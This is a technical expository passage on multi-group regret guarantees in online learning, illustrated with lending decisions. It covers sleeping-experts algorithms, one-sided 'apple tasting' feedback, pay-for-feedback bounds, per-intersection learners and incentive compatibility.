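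The condition compares the group's best rule with every mixture of rules that the learner might use. For each member, the difference is the mixture's loss minus the best rule's loss. The average squared difference must be at most a constant times the average difference. A mixture that is almost as good as the best rule overall must therefore have almost the same loss on nearly every member. This excludes mixtures that do better on some members and worse on others by about the same amount, which are hard to tell apart from the best rule because the average difference is small and the noise is large.

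Sun and colleagues show that the condition holds in several familiar cases:

- Some rule makes no mistakes on the group.
- The group's list contains the best possible rule, and every member's chance of repaying stays a fixed distance away from 50 per cent, for example always above 60 or below 40 per cent.
- The group's best rule beats each of the others by a fixed margin on every intersection within the group.

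If the mistake counts in the earlier example reflect the population, the third case covers rural applicants, because rule D beats rule C by 40 percentage points on the young ones and by 20 on the older ones. The third case does not cover young applicants as a group, so only the slower rate is guaranteed for them. Rule C is their best single rule, but a learner can beat it by switching to rule D for those who are also rural.

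Another construction by Sun and colleagues shows that a group's excess error can be of order 1/√n even when each group has a clear best rule. A quarter of the people never repay, a quarter always repay, and the remaining half repay with a probability very close to 50 per cent. One group consists of those who never repay and the uncertain half, and its best rule is clearly "refuse everyone". The other consists of those who always repay and the same uncertain half, and its best rule is clearly "grant everyone". The learner still has to decide about the uncertain half, and needs a large sample to tell which rule is slightly better there. Whatever the learner does, in some populations of this kind one of the groups has an excess error of order 1/√n with a probability of at least 28 per cent.

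The faster rate requires a different sleeping-experts algorithm, whose regret bound depends on squared differences in loss. Sun and colleagues run it on the sample one person at a time and average its decisions. They don't have to specify in advance which groups meet the condition. Those that do get the faster rate, and the others keep the slower one.

### One learner per group, with AdaNormalHedge on top

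The reduction requires the lender to store a weight for every sleeping expert. That is easy for ten rules and ten groups, but impossible if the rules are all the linear formulas that predict a patient's medical costs from age, weight and other features, since there are infinitely many. Acharya and colleagues avoid the list of rules by splitting the work into two layers. The lower layer has one ordinary learner per group, which may be any algorithm with low overall regret. In the upper layer, AdaNormalHedge treats these learners as its sleeping experts. Each round proceeds as follows:

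1. Each group's learner recommends a decision.
2. AdaNormalHedge draws one learner from those whose groups contain the applicant, and the lender follows its recommendation.
3. Once the outcome is known, AdaNormalHedge updates its weights, and the learner of every group to which the applicant belongs updates itself.

Full feedback lets the lender update each group's learner on every member of the group, including those for whom the lender followed another learner.

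The guarantee combines two comparisons. On the members of g, the lender does nearly as well as g's own learner, with a regret of O(√(T_g log k)). That learner in turn does nearly as well as the best rule for g, with a regret of α_g. Adding the two gives

subgroup regret of g ≤ α_g + O(√(T_g log k)).

With multiplicative weights in the lower layer, this bound is of the same order as the one for the full list of sleeping experts. For ten rules, ten groups and 1,000 members, it is about 96 excess mistakes instead of 68, ignoring constants. But AdaNormalHedge handles only k experts instead of N, and the lower layer can use any efficient method available for the rules.

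For linear formulas with d features and squared error, Acharya and colleagues use an online form of ridge regression, a standard way of fitting such formulas. The regret bound has a term of order d·ln(1 + T_g), a term of order √(T_g ln k), and a term that depends on the size of the coefficients. With ten features and ten groups, the first two terms are about 69 and 48 for a group of 1,000, and about 92 and 152 for a group of 10,000. In large groups, therefore, most of the bound comes from coordinating the groups rather than learning the formula. On medical and census data, this algorithm had lower regret in each group than a single regression for everyone.

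### An application to adaptive experiments

Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design*, use two layers for a different kind of decision. A researcher wants to estimate the average effect of a treatment. Participants arrive one at a time, and for each the researcher chooses a probability p of giving the treatment. The aim is an estimate with as little variance as possible. A participant whose outcome would be y(1) with the treatment and y(0) without it contributes

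y(1)²/p + y(0)²/(1 − p)

to the variance, apart from a term that does not depend on p. If y(1) = 2 and y(0) = 1, the best choice is p = 2/3, which contributes 9, whereas an even split contributes 10. In a group where the two outcomes are reversed, the best choice is 1/3. Someone who belongs to both kinds of group can receive the treatment with only one probability, so the researcher faces the same conflict as the lender.

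In the lower layer of their method, each group has its own learner, which gradually adjusts the group's probability. The upper layer takes a weighted average of the probabilities of the groups the participant belongs to. AdaNormalHedge is unsuitable here because it needs losses within a known range, and the losses here are contributions to the variance, which can become very large when p is close to 0 or 1. Noarov and colleagues therefore designed a new sleeping-experts algorithm that adapts to the scale of the losses. It also has to work with less information, since the researcher sees only one of each participant's two possible outcomes, with the treatment or without it.

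The guarantee is weaker than the one for lending. It bounds each group's regret by order √(kT), up to a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. The bound grows with the square root of the number of groups, k, rather than the square root of its logarithm, and it depends on the horizon T rather than the group's size. It is therefore not useful for a group much smaller than √T.

Noarov and colleagues tested the method on data from a trial by Egypt's largest microfinance organization. The treatment was a new insurance product, and the outcome was how much clients invested in machinery. The researchers resampled the 2,961 clients in the data to get about 15,000 rounds. The method had lower regret than two methods that ignore groups, both overall and on each of two overlapping groups. However, the researchers defined those groups using each client's outcomes with and without the insurance, and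 a real trial would reveal only one of the two. The test shows that the method can exploit groups that need different treatment probabilities, but not that groups based on age or region would be as informative.

### When there are too many groups to list

Both the original reduction and the two-layer algorithm go through the groups one by one. Suppose an application form has 20 yes-or-no questions, and for each question a group can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer. This gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, groups. Their number has little effect on the regret bound, which depends on its natural logarithm, about 22. The difficulty is computation, because each applicant belongs to about a million groups and would wake at least one sleeping expert for each.

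Deng and colleagues replace the list with an optimizer, or oracle, that takes the record of past applicants and returns the pair of a group and a rule for which the lender's regret is largest. Such optimizers often work well in machine learning even when the worst case is intractable. But Okoroafor cites a result by Hazan and Koren that, against an unrestricted adversary, no algorithm with an optimizer can achieve vanishing regret in much less time than the square root of the number of experts. Every efficient method therefore needs some assumption about who applies.

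The main algorithm of Deng and colleagues sets up a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent, who looks for groups that the learner serves badly. The opponent adds fictitious applicants with random weights to the record and uses the optimizer to find the worst pair of rule and group. Repeating this many times gives a random selection of pairs. When the next applicant arrives, the learner chooses the probability of granting the loan that minimizes its worst-case expected regret against this selection. It can always keep this regret close to zero, whatever the outcome. The opponent does nearly as well as if it had named the single worst pair in every round. The regret for the worst pair must therefore be small, and so must the regret of every group.

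The assumption is that applications are "smooth", meaning that none is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution from which the learner can draw samples. With σ = 1, all applications come from the reference distribution, and as σ approaches zero, an adversary can choose them almost freely. The outcomes may be adversarial for any σ. Each group's regret is then of order √(dT log T / σ), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the richness of a family that can be finite even for infinitely many groups. A simpler method for independent applicants has regret of order T^(2/3). Both bounds grow with the horizon T and do not depend on the group's size.

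For finite families, Deng and colleagues also obtain bounds that depend on T_g if the random disturbances meet a technical condition. They show how to meet it when the lender knows in advance every application that could occur. If the number of possible applications is fixed, regret is of order √T_g. If that number is as large as the number of applicants, the bound becomes √T_g · T^(1/4). Deng and colleagues note that this is smaller than √T for groups with fewer than about √T members. But the bound exceeds the number of members in exactly those groups, so it guarantees nothing for them.

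Okoroafor's method, from October 2026, uses the same kind of game but changes the opponent and the learner. It assumes that applications are independent draws from one distribution, which the learner need not know or sample from separately, while outcomes may still be adversarial. The learner selects its pairs before the applicant arrives, then picks at random one of those whose group contains the applicant and follows that pair's rule. The learner's expected regret against the selected pairs is exactly zero whatever the outcome. Every group's regret is of order √(Td), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is now the sum of the VC dimensions of the groups and the rules. This improves on T^(2/3), but the method calls the optimizer about T times per applicant, or about 100 million times in total for 10,000 applicants.

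The table compares the bounds for a group of 10,000 among a million applicants. It ignores constants, logarithms and the richness of the families.

| Method | Main requirement | Regret grows as | Excess mistakes per hundred members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Lykouris | A list of rules and groups | √T_g | 1 |
| Acharya and colleagues | A list of groups and an efficient learner for the rules | √T_g | 1 |
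| Deng and colleagues | A fixed number of possible applications, known in advance | √T_g | 1 |
| Deng and colleagues | Smooth applications | √T | 10 |
| Okoroafor | Independent applications | √T | 10 |
| Deng and colleagues | Independent applicants | T^(2/3) | 100 |

A bound of order √T works for a group that always makes up a tenth of applicants, because the regret per member still tends to zero. It is of little use for a group of 1,000 among a million applicants, because √T is then 1,000 and the bound allows an error on every member. Very large families are meant to include many such narrow groups, so the bound is weak for the groups they were supposed to help.

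The optimizer is also a strong assumption. Okoroafor proves that searching over groups and rules together can be NP-hard even when searching either family alone is easy. An efficient method for the joint search is therefore unlikely to exist in general. The proof relates the search to the problem of dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts. One could alternate between the two easy searches, updating the group and then the rule, but this may stop at a pair far from the worst.

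Okoroafor avoids the joint search in a special case where each person belongs to a limited number of groups and the learner can list those groups. If nobody belongs to more than 32 groups, at most 3,200 groups can each contain one per cent of the population. The learner finds these groups in a sample, trains one rule for each, and combines the rules with a sleeping-experts algorithm, much as in the two-layer method. For a group with a one per cent share, this method needs about a hundredth as much data as the general method to reach the same error rate. This result is for learning from a fixed sample. For online prediction, Deng and colleagues left open whether a learner with an optimizer can achieve regret of o(T_g) when the families are infinite, and Okoroafor's online bound still depends on the horizon.

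## The price of an outcome under one-sided feedback

AdaNormalHedge needs every applicant's outcome, but under one-sided feedback the lender sees only the outcomes of the loans it grants. It never learns which refusals were mistakes, so it cannot calculate its total loss.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced this model in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. It is also called apple tasting, after a toy problem that Grant and Leslie (2021) retell in *Apple Tasting Revisited*. An inspector at a packing plant judges each apple by its appearance and can taste it to make sure. A tasted apple can no longer be sold, but an untasted bad apple goes to market. Granting a loan corresponds to tasting, since it is the only decision that reveals anything. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Apple Tasting* that the same problem arises in spam filtering, because users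 rarely check the messages a filter has removed.

A lender that relies only on the outcomes it sees can keep rejecting applicants who would repay. Suppose the first 1,000 of 10,000 applicants all default and the other 9,000 would all repay. A lender that stops lending after the first 1,000 makes 9,000 more mistakes and sees none of them. To avoid this, it has to keep granting some loans that its rules would reject.

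*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) works out how many such loans to grant when one of the rules is always right. It starts from a deterministic learner that, with full feedback, makes at most M₊ bad loans and M₋ wrongful refusals. The lender grants every loan this learner advises and overrides each refusal with probability √(M₋/T). Its expected number of mistakes is at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋). If M₊ and M₋ are both 10 and there are 10,000 applicants, the lender overrides about 3 per cent of refusals and makes an expected 642 mistakes at most, compared with 20 under full feedback. About half of the 642 are bad loans granted to gain information. Most of the rest are wrongful refusals that the lender repeats until an override exposes the error. The paper leaves open the case where no rule is always right, which is the usual one in lending.

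### Buying outcomes at a fixed price

Blum and Lykouris prove their guarantees in a stricter model called pay-for-feedback. At the start of each round, the lender chooses whether to learn the outcome. If it does, it incurs a loss of 1, whatever the outcome is. Otherwise, it follows one of its rules, incurs the usual loss and does not learn the outcome, even if it grants the loan.

Any guarantee in the pay-for-feedback model also holds under one-sided feedback. The lender runs the pay-for-feedback algorithm and grants a loan whenever the algorithm requests an outcome. The loan reveals the outcome, and the lender's loss is at most 1, the amount the request adds to the algorithm's loss. In all other rounds, the lender follows the algorithm's decision and ignores any outcome it sees. In each round, the lender's loss is at most the algorithm's, so no group's regret is higher.

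Blum and Lykouris chose the stricter model mainly because it makes unbiased estimates easy. Suppose 500 high-income applicants repay 90 per cent of the time and 500 low-income applicants repay 50 per cent of the time, so the true repayment rate is 70 per cent. A lender that grants loans to all the high-income applicants and a tenth of the low-income ones sees 550 outcomes, of which 475, or 86 per cent, are repayments. In pay-for-feedback, the lender chooses at random which outcomes to buy, regardless of its prediction for the applicant, so their repayment rate is 70 per cent on average.

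They also use this model because it is sometimes more realistic, for example when an organization has to survey people about their experience whether or not it accepted them, and because it makes lower bounds easier to prove.

### Why the price leads to T^(2/3)

Consider a single group that contains everyone, and suppose that the lender buys m outcomes. It divides the T applicants into m phases of equal length, buys the outcome of one randomly chosen applicant in each phase, and updates multiplicative weights only at the end of the phase. This has two costs:

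- The lender pays m for the outcomes.
- On the m chosen applicants, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most 2√(m ln N). The lender's probabilities stay the same throughout a phase, so each chosen applicant stands in for T/m people. Expected regret over everyone is therefore at most T/m times as large, or 2T√(ln N / m).

The second cost is standard in label-efficient prediction, where the learner can observe a fixed number of outcomes instead of paying a price for each. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) includes a bound of the same form.

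If m = T^a, then ignoring constants and logarithms the two costs are T^a and T^(1−a/2). The first grows with a and the second shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when a = 1 − a/2, so a = 2/3 and regret is of order T^(2/3). (Blum and Lykouris print the solution as a = 2, which is a misprint.) With the constants included, the best number of purchases is (T² ln N)^(1/3), and the total is three times that number. For two rules and 10,000 applicants, the bound gives:

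| Outcomes bought | Cost of buying | Regret from limited information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,665 | 1,765 |
| 411 | 411 | 821 | 1,232 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 527 | 1,527 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 333 | 2,833 |

Even with the best schedule, the bound is 1,232 excess mistakes, compared with 167 under full feedback. With a million applicants, the bound is 2.7 per cent of decisions, compared with 0.17 per cent under full feedback.

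No other way of choosing which outcomes to observe can improve on the exponent 2/3. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) studies a family of problems that includes the "revealing action" problem, in which one action always incurs a loss of 1 and reveals everything, while the others reveal nothing. This is pay-for-feedback with a separate action for each rule. The argument for the paper's lower bound is easy to follow with two rules, "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone". Suppose that each errs about half the time, but one makes ε fewer mistakes per applicant on average. To find out which, the lender needs about 1/ε² outcomes, and observing each one adds about half a mistake compared with following either rule. If the lender observes far fewer, it will often settle on the wrong rule and have regret of about εT. Regret is therefore at least of the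 order of the smaller of 1/ε² and εT. The adversary can maximize this bound by choosing ε = T^(−1/3), which makes both quantities equal to T^(2/3). For a million applicants, this ε is one percentage point, and detecting a difference that small takes about 10,000 outcomes.

The constant in the theorem is at most about 1/150, so for 10,000 applicants and two rules, the lower bound is only about three excess mistakes. The theorem rules out a smaller exponent, but it gives little information about how many mistakes a lender of this size must make. *Regret minimization under partial monitoring* gives a matching result for a broader class of games with incomplete feedback, where regret per round cannot in general fall faster than T^(−1/3).

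The same limit applies to each group separately. Blum and Lykouris note that, even if groups were disjoint, no pay-for-feedback learner could guarantee each group regret of smaller order than T_g^(2/3), where T_g is the number of members in group g. Ignoring constants, this bound is 10 excess mistakes per hundred members in a group of 1,000, compared with about 3 under full feedback.

### When the informative decision is also a candidate

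When a real lender grants a loan to learn the outcome, the loss is not fixed, because the loan was the right decision if the applicant repays. For the two rules above, about 1/ε² loans still reveal which is better. If "grant everyone" is better, those loans lose nothing relative to the best rule. If "refuse everyone" is better, each loan loses only ε on average, so together they lose about 1/ε rather than 1/ε². The smaller of 1/ε and εT is largest at ε = T^(−1/2), where both equal √T.

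*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. In apple tasting, the revealing action is one of the choices themselves, while in label-efficient prediction it is a separate action that adds to the learner's loss. Alon and colleagues turn this into a general test, under which regret of order √T is possible, up to logarithms, if the learner can observe the loss of each action either by taking that action or by taking any other. Apple tasting meets this condition because granting reveals both its own loss and that of refusing. Pay-for-feedback does not, because the lender can observe the loss of granting only by buying the outcome.

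The calculation with ε assumes that one rule is better by a steady amount. Raman and colleagues prove the √T rate for any list of N rules and any sequence of applicants, which settles the question that Helmbold and colleagues left open. Their algorithm, EXP4.AT, is a version of multiplicative weights. In each round:

1. The lender adds up the share q of the total weight held by rules that advise granting the loan.
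2. It grants the loan with probability p = (1 − η)q + η, where η is the learning rate. Even if every rule advises refusal, it grants the loan with probability η.
3. If it grants the loan, it sees the outcome and records an estimated loss of 1/p for every rule that was wrong. If it refuses, it records zero for every rule.
4. It multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss).

A wrong rule receives an estimated loss of 1/p with probability p, so on average its estimate equals its true loss of 1. Dividing by p corrects the selection bias that Blum and Lykouris avoided by choosing at random which outcomes to pay for. With η = √(ln N / 2T), expected regret is at most 3√(T ln N). For two rules and 10,000 applicants, this bound is about 250 excess mistakes, roughly a fifth of the best pay-for-feedback figure. When all the rules advise refusal, the lender still lends only 0.6 per cent of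 the time.

Dividing by a small p makes the estimates very noisy, so it is less obvious why such rare observations are enough. Suppose that rules with 99 per cent of the weight advise refusal, so p is about 0.01, and that the applicant would repay. The lender usually refuses and records nothing, but one time in a hundred it grants the loan and records a loss of 100 for each rule that advised refusal. The usual analysis adds a term to the regret bound for the average squared estimate, with each rule weighted by its share. Here that average is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, which is far too large for a √T bound.

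However, the learner's probabilities depend only on differences between the rules' estimated losses. Recording a loss of 100 for 99 per cent of the weight therefore has the same effect as recording a gain of 100 for the other 1 per cent. Measuring the estimates from their weighted average reduces the average square from 99 to 0.99. If the applicant would default, only the rules that advised granting the loan receive large estimates. These rules hold 1 per cent of the weight, so the average square is about 1. The noise therefore stays bounded however rarely the lender grants a loan.

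This cancellation does not occur in pay-for-feedback, because the chance of seeing an outcome does not depend on what the rules advise. If the lender buys one outcome in a hundred while two equally weighted rules disagree, the average square is 25 even when measured from the weighted average, and it doubles each time the lender halves its purchases. Under one-sided feedback, a lender whose equally weighted rules disagree grants about half the loans and so sees about half the outcomes.

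Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe another method, comparison probing, for choosing between granting everyone and refusing everyone. It doesn't use estimated losses. The lender normally refuses everyone, but in each round it has a small probability κ of starting a probe, during which it grants every loan. The probe continues for as long as granting has had a lower total loss than refusing since the probe began. It ends after one loan if the first applicant defaults, but if the first ten repay, it continues until defaults have cancelled out that lead.

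A completed probe adds at most one mistake compared with refusing everyone, and the expected number of probes is at most κT. The lender may also keep refusing people after granting has become the better policy. On average it misses at most 1/κ chances to start a probe that would have lasted to the end, and each missed chance adds at most one mistake. With κ = 1/√T, the extra mistakes from each source are of order √T, or about 100 for 10,000 applicants. The rate stays the same even if the lender incurs an extra loss of 1 every time it switches between granting and refusing, whereas the standard approach of dividing the sequence into phases then achieves only T^(2/3).

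### What remains open for overlapping groups

If the groups are disjoint, the lender can run a separate copy of EXP4.AT for each one, which guarantees regret of at most 3√(T_g ln N). With two rules and a group of 1,000, this bound is 79 excess mistakes, compared with 266 under the best pay-for-feedback schedule. The T_g^(2/3) limit therefore does not apply to disjoint groups when a loan reveals its own outcome.

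Overlapping groups make this harder. In EXP4.AT, the learning rate η is also the minimum probability of granting a loan, and its best value depends on the size of the group. With two rules, it is 1.9 per cent for a group of 1,000 people and 0.6 per cent for a group of 10,000. The lender can use only one probability for someone who belongs to both groups.

None of these results gives a regret bound of order √T_g for all overlapping groups at once under one-sided feedback, and the review of earlier research in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* by Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) doesn't mention one. That paper's theorems concern a learner that chooses the order in which it considers cases, as a company might when deciding which job candidates to interview first. Even with this freedom, regret grows as the square root of the number of cases, up to logarithms, when no rule is always right. Blum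 and Lykouris prove all three of their guarantees for overlapping groups in the pay-for-feedback setting, where T_g^(2/3) is the best achievable rate. They describe making finer use of the feedback as an open direction.

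## A separate learner for every intersection

The simplest way to extend the phased algorithm from one group to many overlapping ones is to run a separate copy for every intersection. All members of an intersection belong to exactly the same groups, so only one copy handles each applicant. Blum and Lykouris obtain one of their three guarantees for limited feedback this way. The regret bound can grow exponentially with the number of groups, but this method ensures that no group can gain much by hiding its rules from the lender, which their full-feedback algorithm does not.

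### Phases within an intersection

Consider an intersection with m members. Its learner chooses among the general rules and the rules of every group to which those members belong, at most N rules in all. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The lender reads an applicant's group memberships and passes the applicant to the learner for that exact combination.
2. Each learner divides its applicants, in order of arrival, into m^(2/3) phases of m^(1/3) people.
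3. In each phase, the learner buys one randomly chosen outcome and then updates its multiplicative weights, as in the single-group version. The learners for other intersections stay as they are.

An intersection of 1,000 people has 100 phases of ten people each, so the lender buys 100 outcomes. The lender needs to know m to set the phase length. If it doesn't know m, it can start with a guess of one, then double the guess and restart the learner each time the guess proves too low. This multiplies the bound given below by a factor of less than three.

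By the same calculation as for a single group, the purchases cost m^(2/3) and the regret from limited information is at most 2m^(2/3)√(ln N). Adding the two costs gives

regret on the intersection ≤ (1 + 2√(ln N)) · m^(2/3).

For 1,000 people and two rules, this is about 267 excess mistakes, almost the same as under the best possible schedule.

In an intersection of m people, the lender buys the outcomes of a share m^(−1/3) of them. The share rises as intersections get smaller, from 1 per cent for a million people to 10 per cent for 1,000, 50 per cent for eight and 100 per cent for one. Under one-sided feedback, each purchase is a loan, so people with rare combinations of memberships are the most likely to receive a loan that no rule recommends.

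### Where the exponential comes from

The best rule for group g is on the list of every learner that serves members of g. Each of these learners does nearly as well as that rule on its own intersection, so the group's regret is at most the sum of their bounds:

subgroup regret of g ≤ (1 + 2√(ln N)) · Σ_i m_i^(2/3),

where the sum covers the intersections inside g and m_i is the size of each.

Splitting a group makes this sum larger because each learner has to start from nothing. For 8,000 people in a single intersection, it is 8,000^(2/3) = 400. For eight intersections of 1,000, it is 8 × 100 = 800. Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for bounding sums of products, gives the worst case. If I_g is the number of intersections inside g, then

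Σ_i m_i^(2/3) · 1 ≤ (Σ_i m_i)^(2/3) · (Σ_i 1)^(1/3) = T_g^(2/3) · I_g^(1/3).

The two sides are equal when all the intersections have the same size, as in the example, where 8^(1/3) = 2. If 7,300 of the 8,000 people were in one intersection and the other seven had 100 each, the sum would be about 527, and splitting would raise the bound by only a third.

The exponential enters through I_g. Since k groups allow up to 2^k intersections, I_g^(1/3) is at most 2^(k/3), and Blum and Lykouris's theorem follows:

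subgroup regret of g = O(2^(k/3) · T_g^(2/3) · √(log N)).

Adding three groups can double this bound. The factor 2^(k/3) is about 10 for ten groups and about 100 for twenty. This factor is slightly too large even in the worst case, because at most half of the 2^k combinations include membership in g.

Dividing by T_g shows what matters to an individual member. The bound on regret per member is (1 + 2√(ln N)) divided by the cube root of the average number of people per intersection. For two rules, this gives:

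| Average people per intersection | Excess mistakes allowed per hundred members |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 5.7 |

If the average is below 19, the bound allows a mistake on every member and so guarantees nothing. With 20 groups and every combination occurring, a group would need about ten million members to reach an average of 19.

### Counting the intersections that occur

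In practice, many combinations never occur. The lender can create a learner when the first applicant with a new combination arrives. It then never has more learners than applicants, and each applicant involves only one learner, so the computation is light. The factor in the regret bound depends only on the combinations that occur within the group.

Suppose the lender lists two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands. That makes 11 groups, which would allow 2,048 intersections if the memberships were unrelated. But each applicant has one sex, one ethnic group and one age band, so only 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 intersections can occur. The number inside a group depends on the other two attributes:

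| Group | Intersections inside it | Factor I_g^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Women, or men | 20 | 2.7 |
| One ethnic group | 8 | 2.0 |
| One age band | 10 | 2.2 |

The general formula gives 2^(11/3), or 12.7, for all of them. For 10,000 women and two rules, a factor of 12.7 would make the bound about 15,700 excess mistakes, more than the number of women. With the correct factor, the bound is about 3,360, or 34 per hundred women. A learner that served only women would have a bound of about 12 per hundred.

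The same count determines how much an addition to the list raises the bound. If the lender adds a group containing everyone, k rises by one but no intersection splits, so the bound for women stays the same apart from the logarithm of the number of rules. If the lender adds an attribute with ten possible values, the number of intersections inside the women's group can rise tenfold, which would multiply the bound for women by 2.2.

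Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a larger example for audits in Europe. Three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities make 30 groups and 2,592 intersections. Each nationality contains 216 of these, so its factor is 6, far below 2^(30/3) = 1,024. But a nationality with 4,000 members would still average fewer than 19 people per intersection, and the bound would be useless. Himmelreich and colleagues consider their count conservative, partly because it leaves out age.

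Small intersections also make it hard to check a learner's accuracy. If the 10,000 women are spread evenly, each of their intersections has 500 members, and the lender buys about 63 outcomes in each. If a rule is correct for about 90 per cent of those 63 people, the lender could be confident only that its accuracy exceeds about 84 per cent. This uses the stricter of the two tests that Himmelreich and colleagues propose, under which a model counts as unfair until there is evidence that it is fair. The calculation ignores the added uncertainty from testing 40 intersections at once.

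### Data that separate learners do not share

Hölder's inequality gives only an upper bound, so separate learners might do much better than this bound. Sun and colleagues show that splitting can in fact hurt performance. Their result is for a fixed sample of n independent applicants whose outcomes are all visible, so it separates the effect of splitting from that of limited feedback.

In their construction, adapted here to lending, people fall into k equally common types. Each of the k groups excludes a different type and includes everyone else, so the intersections are the k types. The only rules are "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone". All applicants have the same chance of repaying, either slightly above or slightly below one half, so a single rule is best for every type and every group. The method under test instead chooses a rule separately for each type, taking the one that made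 fewer mistakes on the sampled applicants of that type.

Sun and colleagues set the distance from one half at (1/16)√(k/n), which is small enough for the n/k or so applicants of one type to give a misleading majority almost half the time. For any group, in at least one of the two populations, the method then has an excess error of at least

(1/256) · √(k / n_g)

with a probability of at least one third, where n_g is the expected number of group members in the sample.

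With 1,024 types and 102,400 applicants, for example, each type has about 100 applicants, and the chance of repaying is 50.6 or 49.4 per cent, depending on the type. Taking a majority within each type picks the wrong rule for about 45 per cent of the types on average, while a majority over the whole sample would pick the wrong rule only about once in 30,000 samples. The better rule errs on 49.4 per cent of people and the separately fitted rules on about 49.9 per cent, so separate fitting loses nearly all of the better rule's small advantage over random guessing.

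A sleeping-experts method shares data across types, because the copy of a rule made for one group learns from all the types in that group. Its error bound grows with √(log k), which is 2.6 for 1,024 groups, while the lower bound for separate fitting grows with √k, which is 32. These figures compare only growth rates, and the lower bound also has a small constant, 1/256, so it exceeds the upper bound for sleeping experts only when the number of groups is very large.

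The argument depends on the number of equally common intersections, not the number of groups that create them. Ten overlapping groups can create 1,024 intersections, and the same calculation then gives a factor of 32. This agrees with Hölder's inequality for full feedback, where each intersection has regret of order √m_i and splitting multiplies the bound by I_g^(1/2). In pay-for-feedback the factor is only I_g^(1/3), but the bound it multiplies is already larger.

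### A reason to hide a rule

Separate learners have an advantage when groups supply the rules. A consumer organization representing young borrowers may have commissioned several rules and can choose which to give the lender. A learner is incentive compatible if no group can lower its average loss by hiding some of its rules, except by an amount that tends to zero as the group grows.

A group can sometimes lower its loss by hiding a rule, even though a longer list can only make the group's standard stricter. This is possible because the regret guarantee is only an upper limit on the loss, and a group may do much better than that limit. Blum and Lykouris give an example in which a group lowers its average loss under AdaNormalHedge from at least 0.15 to 0.10 by hiding a rule, which proves that the algorithm is not incentive compatible.

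A lending example with the same averages shows how this can happen. Equal numbers of young urban and young rural applicants arrive in turn. The young applicants' organization has rules E and F, the rural applicants' organization has rule G, and the lender has no general rules. To keep the arithmetic simple, each rule has the same loss for every member of an intersection:

| | Young, urban | Young, rural | All young |
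|---|---|---|---|
| Rule E | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rule F | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rule G | asleep | 0.20 | – |

Suppose first that the young applicants' organization reveals both rules. AdaNormalHedge keeps one regret counter for rule E across all young applicants. Rule E does badly on the rural ones, and after ten applicants the counter has fallen to about −1.2, which reduces the rule's weight to zero. The counter never recovers, because each young rural applicant lowers it by at least 0.4 and each young urban applicant raises it by only 0.15. The learner therefore uses rule F for young urban applicants, although rule E makes no mistakes on them. For young rural applicants it uses rules F and G, and eventually only rule F. So the average loss of young applicants is at least 0.15 once rule E's weight is zero.

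Now suppose the organization hides rule F. Only rule E is awake for young urban applicants, so the learner follows it regardless of its counter, and the loss on these applicants is zero. For young rural applicants, the learner soon follows rule G, with a loss of 0.20. The average loss over all young applicants falls to 0.10.

AdaNormalHedge's regret guarantee holds in both cases. With both rules revealed, the young applicants' regret is about zero, because rule F also has a loss of 0.15. With rule F hidden, their regret is −0.20 per member, because rule E alone would have a loss of 0.30. Hiding rule F makes the benchmark easier to meet, yet the learner's loss also falls, from 0.15 to 0.10.

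Hiding rule F lowers the loss of young urban applicants from 0.15 to zero but raises that of young rural applicants from 0.15 to 0.20. Because the definition treats a group as a single player, this counts as a gain for young people even though half of them are worse off.

A learner for each intersection would choose differently:

| Long-run loss | Young, urban | Young, rural | All young |
|---|---|---|---|
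| AdaNormalHedge, both rules revealed | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AdaNormalHedge, rule F hidden | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Separate learners, both rules revealed | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Separate learners, rule F hidden | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Rule E's mistakes on rural applicants don't affect the urban learner, so it keeps following rule E. Rule F gives the rural learner another option without displacing rule E elsewhere. Young people as a whole now do best by revealing both rules.

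### Why separate multiplicative weights remove the reason

Blum and Lykouris prove that running multiplicative weights separately on each intersection is incentive compatible. The proof uses the fact that this algorithm does neither much worse nor much better than the best rule on its list. Most analyses of online learning show only that it does not do much worse.

The lower limit on the loss is easiest to prove for Hedge, a close variant of multiplicative weights that multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the rule's loss in that round and η is the learning rate. Let L be the learner's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best of N rules. Because the exponential function is convex, the total weight in each round is multiplied by at least e^(−η × the learner's expected loss). The total weight starts at N, so it ends at N·e^(−ηL) or more. It is also at most N·e^(−ηL*),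 since no rule has a larger weight than the best one. Hence L is at least L* when the learning rate is fixed.

Incentive compatibility follows from comparing two runs of the learner on one intersection:

loss with all rules revealed ≤ loss of the best rule + regret bound

≤ loss of the best rule that is not hidden + regret bound

≤ loss with some rules hidden + regret bound.

The middle step holds because removing rules from a list cannot improve the best rule on it. The last step uses the lower limit just proved. By hiding rules, a group can therefore gain at most the sum of the ordinary regret bounds of its intersections, and this gain per member tends to zero as the intersections grow.

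The argument also applies to the phased algorithm. Its purchases follow a fixed schedule, so hiding a rule does not change their cost. The gain on an intersection is at most the other part of the bound, 2m^(2/3)√(ln N). With 1,000 people and two rules, this is 167 mistakes, so the protection is weak unless the intersection is large.

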